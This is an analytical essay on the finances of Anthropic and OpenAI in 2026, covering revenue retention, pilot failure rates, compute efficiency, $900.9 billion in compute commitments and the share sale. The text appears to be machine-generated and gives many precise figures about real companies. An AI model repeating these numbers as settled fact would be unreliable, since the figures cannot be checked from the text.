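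Some start-ups buy Claude with venture capital rather than profits, but there is no figure for how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from them. If such a start-up charges its users less than it pays for the model, it can keep buying the model only until its funding runs out, unless it raises its prices or finds a cheaper model.

Anthropic may also turn away some revenue. According to Nolan, it estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months.

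Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September. In June, PitchBook had conservatively estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. Total revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. If the retention figure covers all customers and compares those same quarters, companies that were already using Claude a year earlier would have generated about three-quarters of that revenue and most of the growth.

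Companies can't keep multiplying their spending by nine. A customer that went from $1 million to $9 million would have to spend $81 million the following year to grow at the same rate. Retention will therefore fall a long way even if every customer is satisfied. At 200%, existing customers' total spending would still have doubled.

### How pilots can fail while sales multiply

Suppose 100 companies each spend $100,000 on a pilot and 75 of them stop, which is the failure rate implied by the MIT report's chart for organisations that piloted custom tools. If each of the remaining 25 then spends $3.6 million a year, the group's total spending rises from $10 million to $90 million, a retention rate of 900%. Sales can therefore grow even when most pilots fail, as long as the remaining customers spend far more than they did at first.

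The two sets of evidence also come largely from different periods. About 96% of the revenue Anthropic had recognised by September 2026 came after the MIT researchers finished in June 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in most of the pilots they heard about. Some companies whose pilots failed in 2024 may have succeeded on a second attempt, although sales figures alone can't show how many.

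Another possible explanation is that the MIT report's headline failure rate covered custom tools and left out general subscriptions, which the report found far more successful. This explains only a minor part of Anthropic's growth, since subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while usage charges brought in $26.3 billion. Usage charges include programming agents, which don't fit well into either of the report's two categories, but also the custom tools that the report found so often stalled. Subscriptions probably matter more at OpenAI. Customers are likely to keep them because a $20 monthly fee is easy to justify, but a fixed fee limits how much revenue each user can add.

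Employees' private purchases account for even less of Anthropic's revenue. Its smaller customers supply only 26%, and they include hobbyists and firms with a handful of staff. The other 74% comes from accounts too large for most workers to hide from their finance department. Private use may still have led companies to sign some of those contracts, and a company that bans personal accounts could become a larger customer by buying official ones.

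The customer data fit better with spending concentrated among a few heavy users. Software work probably accounts for much of it, although Anthropic's share of revenue from coding isn't public. 程 describes programming as one of Claude's strongest uses, and if investors guessed right, two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, supplied 24% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Programming agents are expensive because they read files, run tests and revise their work, and each step uses tokens. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. A task in which an agent reads five million tokens and writes 200,000 therefore costs $24, more than a month's basic subscription, before any discount for text the agent has already read. If a programmer assigned ten such tasks each working day, the usage would cost the employer about $5,000 a month.

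Revenue from coding is more likely to last than revenue from vague projects, because programmers can test whether code works. But it may not stay with the same AI company. Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release does better at a particular task, according to Sacra. Cursor has built its own coding model on top of an open Chinese one. Growth will also eventually have to come from other professions, whose work is often harder to check.

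Finally, firms may be paying before they know whether they benefit. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies' "sticker shock" at their AI bills and cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies, from which the consulting firm Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Sam Altman called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Anthropic's sales still rose by 47% in the following quarter, so any backlash had not yet reduced its customers' total spending.

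High retention is some evidence that customers are not just experimenting, since a company that learned nothing useful in a year would be unlikely to spend nine times as much. But 81% of the $35.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the 12 months to September 2026 came in the last six months. The large companies in the MIT report took at least nine months to go from pilot to full implementation, so many customers have probably not yet judged the results of their increased spending. Few would have to break a contract to cut back. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to recognise, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

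## Whether the revenue covers training and contracted computing

By early November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which was about 65 times its contracted revenue. Its recent sales have probably repaid the cost of developing its models, and they come close to covering all its present costs. But sales at this level would not pay for the computing it has ordered for late 2027 onwards. OpenAI is further behind, spending about two dollars for every dollar it earns.

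### Do single models repay their cost?

In 2025 Dario Amodei argued that AI companies lose money even though their individual models are profitable. He compared each model to a company that makes money while its owner is "founding another company that's much more expensive" (quoted in Dubach). In his example, each model earns twice its training cost but costs ten times as much to train as the last, so the company's yearly loss grows from $800 million to $8 billion.

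The losses end when costs grow slowly enough for one model's revenue to cover the cost of the next. Suppose the $10 billion model in the example brings in $20 billion the following year. If its successor also costs $10 billion, the company makes a $10 billion profit that year. If the successor costs $20 billion, the company breaks even, and if it costs $100 billion, the company loses $80 billion.

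A disappointing model loses more money the later it comes. If the $10 billion model brings in only $5 billion, the company loses $5 billion on it, over four times the combined profit from the two earlier models. Dubach points out that the argument depends on customers paying enough for each successive improvement.

A model that earns twice its training cost in revenue can cover that cost only if its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, is at least 50%. Anthropic was projecting a gross margin of about 40% in late 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues. At OpenAI's 30% margin, a model has to earn 3.3 times its training cost to cover it.

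They tested the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Over those four months, OpenAI had about $6 billion in sales and about $4 billion in inference costs, which left $2 billion, or $500 million a month. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. Recovering the research and development spending at that rate would have taken ten months, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

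Even a gross margin of 45%, the top of the estimated 90% range, would not have closed the gap, because it gives a surplus of only $2.7 billion. Counting the computing for non-paying users as marketing would raise the central estimate of the surplus to between $3.6 billion and $4 billion, still less than $5 billion.

The development cost is less certain. The $5 billion is everything OpenAI spent on research over four months, including any work on other products. If less than 40% of it went into GPT-5, the model repaid its cost, but the estimate leaves out any work on GPT-5 before April 2025. The size of a model's final training run doesn't help much in estimating its share of research spending. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, yet OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion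 in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Older models may earn better margins than frontier models. The forecasting firm FutureSearch had predicted that OpenAI's margins on model access would stay above 50% through 2025. It later concluded that cheaper older models and enterprise deals had kept the average above 50%, but that margins on frontier models had not stayed above that level.

### Anthropic's present costs

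Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its compute efficiency, the ratio of revenue to computing costs, was just under 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025, meaning that computing cost more than the company earned in sales. The ratio rose to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, as Tully reports, before falling to 1.72.

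In the table, the first-quarter figures and all the other costs are calculated from the published accounts.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing | Compute efficiency | Other costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | 1.40 | $3.0bn | –$1.7bn |
| Second | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 2.08 | $5.0bn | +$1.0bn |
| Third | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 1.72 | $7.7bn | –$0.6bn |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, attributes this change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

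The short-term computing is harder to exclude because it made up half of the quarter's computing bill, and Anthropic could hardly have grown as it did without that capacity. The company could have avoided only the premium over long-term prices, which it describes as significant but does not quantify. If the premium was 30%, the same capacity under long-term contracts would have cost about $1.2 billion less.

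Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, despite operating losses of about $1.3 billion over the same period. Charges for donations and for paying staff in shares reduce profit but use no cash.

Sacra points out that compute efficiency differs from gross margin because the computing bill covers more than serving customers. But compute efficiency does show how low the margin could be. If inference had taken the entire $9.9 billion computing bill in the third quarter, Anthropic would still have kept 42% of its revenue before paying cloud partners' fees. Epoch AI estimates that inference took about 40% of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025 and research took the rest. If that split still held, the margin would have been about 77%. The true margin is probably between the two, because serving twelve times the sales must have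 taken far more computing and so probably raised inference's share.

These accounts support Amodei's argument better than GPT-5 does. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of about $0.4 billion after paying for its current research. The models it was selling came mostly from earlier research, which almost certainly cost less, since Anthropic's total computing costs were about $6.4 billion in the previous six months, compared with $15.4 billion from April to September. Its sales would therefore also have covered the research behind those models.

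Whether this lasts depends on whether sales keep pace with computing costs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts OpenAI's growth rate at threefold. If Anthropic's sales kept growing at their third-quarter rate, its revenue would multiply by 4.6 in a year, only slightly faster than its computing costs. A further slowdown in sales growth would therefore push the company into larger losses unless it also slowed its spending.

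### OpenAI's present costs

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on about $10 billion of revenue, The Next Web reported. The loss is larger when share-based pay is included. Anthropic had an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion in the same quarter.

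OpenAI's loss has not shrunk much relative to its revenue. In 2025 it spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, including share-based pay. Without the roughly $6 billion of shares that Sevilla and colleagues say it awarded to employees that year, it spent about $2.14, compared with $2.09 in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue almost tripled over the year to that quarter, and costs grew nearly as fast.

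### The computing already ordered

Anthropic's prospectus of 10 November 2026 listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The $451.6 billion must therefore include the first year's payments.

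| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

Press reports in October gave smaller totals. Forlini (2026) reported up to $567 billion, Tully added up $630 billion across seven contracts, and Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion. The first version of the prospectus had left the overall total blank.

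October's revenue run-rate of $81 billion is more than the $70.7 billion due in the first year, but Anthropic also had other costs of about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, or $23 billion a year, excluding the donation charges. If sales and these other costs stayed level, the company would fall about $12 billion short in the first year and $59 billion short in each of the next few, and its $131 billion of cash would last roughly three years.

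To break even between late 2027 and 2030, Anthropic would need average sales of about $140 billion a year, or 1.7 times October's run-rate. That assumes its other costs don't grow. If those costs stay at a third of revenue, it would need about $176 billion. Sales would pass both figures within six months if they kept growing at October's rate of 14% a month, but would take three to five years to do so at 20% a year.

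These sums cover only the computing Anthropic has already ordered. The total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments because those agreements have no fixed value, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Mowshowitz expects the company to need still more computing.

Anthropic may not have to meet all of its commitments. When they totalled $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion of that was in agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions. Many of the conditions require suppliers to raise money, find sites and obtain permits, so they protect Anthropic if a data centre is never built but not if customers stop buying. Ending these agreements would also bring little relief at first, because only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls in the first 12 months.

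The agreements with the three big cloud companies are firmer. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic pays only as the companies deliver that capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), so a late data centre delays payment.

Some of the money will buy equipment that lasts. Anthropic used to rent nearly all its computing but now sometimes buys the chips and other gear, which Tully says account for around 80% of a data centre's cost. If it spends $10 billion on chips that last five years, it pays the cash upfront but records a cost of $2 billion a year. Anthropic could keep using those chips after a slowdown without paying rent, but it would also bear the loss if newer chips made them obsolete.

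Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's computing deals at about $750 billion in September 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's revenue run-rate, while Anthropic's commitments are about 11 times its run-rate. These multiples are hard to interpret without a payment schedule, but OpenAI also has to fund its commitments while losses from its existing operations roughly equal its revenue.

### Where sceptics and defenders disagree

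Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry's finances, published OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which are still the best evidence for the sceptics. Drawing on Anthropic's accounts, Mowshowitz called the company profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. By the usual accounting measure, however, Anthropic made an operating loss in that half and again in the third quarter. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which company is typical and how to measure profit.

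Sceptics also doubt that today's sales will last. Kahn stresses that customers can leave while Anthropic's bills stay fixed. A fall of just 13% from October's run-rate would leave a year's sales below the $70.7 billion due. The best reply is that Anthropic has so far ordered too little computing. It would not have paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term capacity if it had servers sitting unused. But that reflects demand in 2026, and the company generally orders computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so its orders depend on forecasts of later demand.

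Amodei says Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Taken literally, this leaves about a 10% chance that demand falls below the plan. The plan also relies on the forecasts being sound, which is hard to judge for a company whose quarterly growth has varied between 47% and 144% within a year.

Prices are also disputed. A comment on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* gives DeepSeek's undiscounted price for its V4-Pro model as $3.48 per million output tokens, about a sixth of what Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5. Many customers evidently think the better model is worth the difference. If competition had forced Anthropic to cut prices by 10% and usage had stayed the same, its third-quarter operating loss would have been about $2.3 billion instead of $0.6 billion.

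The prospectus strengthens the objection that a developer can't simply stop paying for research. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise optimistic about Anthropic's finances, says the company's core plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

The two sides also differ on how long outside money will last. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, used Anthropic's example to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing. But suppliers also face financial limits, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If lenders pull back, some promised data centres may be finished late or never built, which would reduce Anthropic's bills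 but also its capacity to serve customers.

### How much revenue the industry needs

In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), the best-known early estimate, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia calculated that paying for one year's data-centre building would require $600 billion in yearly revenue. He took Nvidia's expected annual chip sales of $150 billion, doubled them to include the other costs of data centres, and doubled the result again to allow for the profit margin of the companies using the chips. The estimate is based on 2024 prices and volumes, so it is out of date.

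In 2025 the consulting firm Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for its expected computing needs, and would fall $800 billion short. J.P. Morgan estimated the same year that earning a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require $650 billion of annual revenue indefinitely. The two figures differ so much partly because J.P. Morgan started from a rate of return on capital, while Bain started from global demand for computing. Both estimates predate most of Anthropic's growth.

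Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined annual revenue run-rate of about $131 billion in the autumn of 2026, a fifth of J.P. Morgan's figure. That total understates the industry's revenue because it leaves out Google, Microsoft and many smaller sellers. But adding up every company's sales would count some revenue twice, because software companies pay Anthropic out of what their own customers pay them.

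The Financial Times more recently calculated that Anthropic would need $602 billion in annual sales to justify its own commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). The newspaper treated the commitments as $1 trillion of invested capital and assumed a required return of 20%, or $200 billion a year after tax. At a 17% tax rate, Anthropic would need $241 billion of operating profit, which would require $602 billion of sales at a 40% operating margin.

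This is far too high as a test of whether Anthropic can pay its bills. Much of the $900.9 billion is rent and service charges that Anthropic will pay over 19 years, and an operating margin already deducts those costs. Requiring a 20% return on the same money counts much of it twice. The $140 billion to $176 billion calculated above is a better guide to breaking even through 2030, although shareholders will want more than to break even.

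### What Anthropic's share sale shows

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. According to EconoTimes, the company had offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise up to $64.35 billion, alongside a separate $26 billion placement. Existing shareholders were also selling, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company receives nothing from their shares. The most it could raise was therefore about $90 billion.

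That would pay for about 15 months of computing at the first year's rate, or a tenth of the total commitments. The sale supports Hutcheson's view that money is not yet the limit, because investors bought after seeing the third-quarter loss and the $900.9 billion. It also gives Anthropic more time for its revenue to catch up if growth slows.

The sale doesn't show that Anthropic's revenue will cover training and contracted computing. Before the sale, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. PitchBook had calculated that even a valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at gross margins of 40% to 50%. Buyers at about twice that valuation were betting on sales several times larger than Anthropic needs to pay for its computing, so the company could meet every commitment and still disappoint them.
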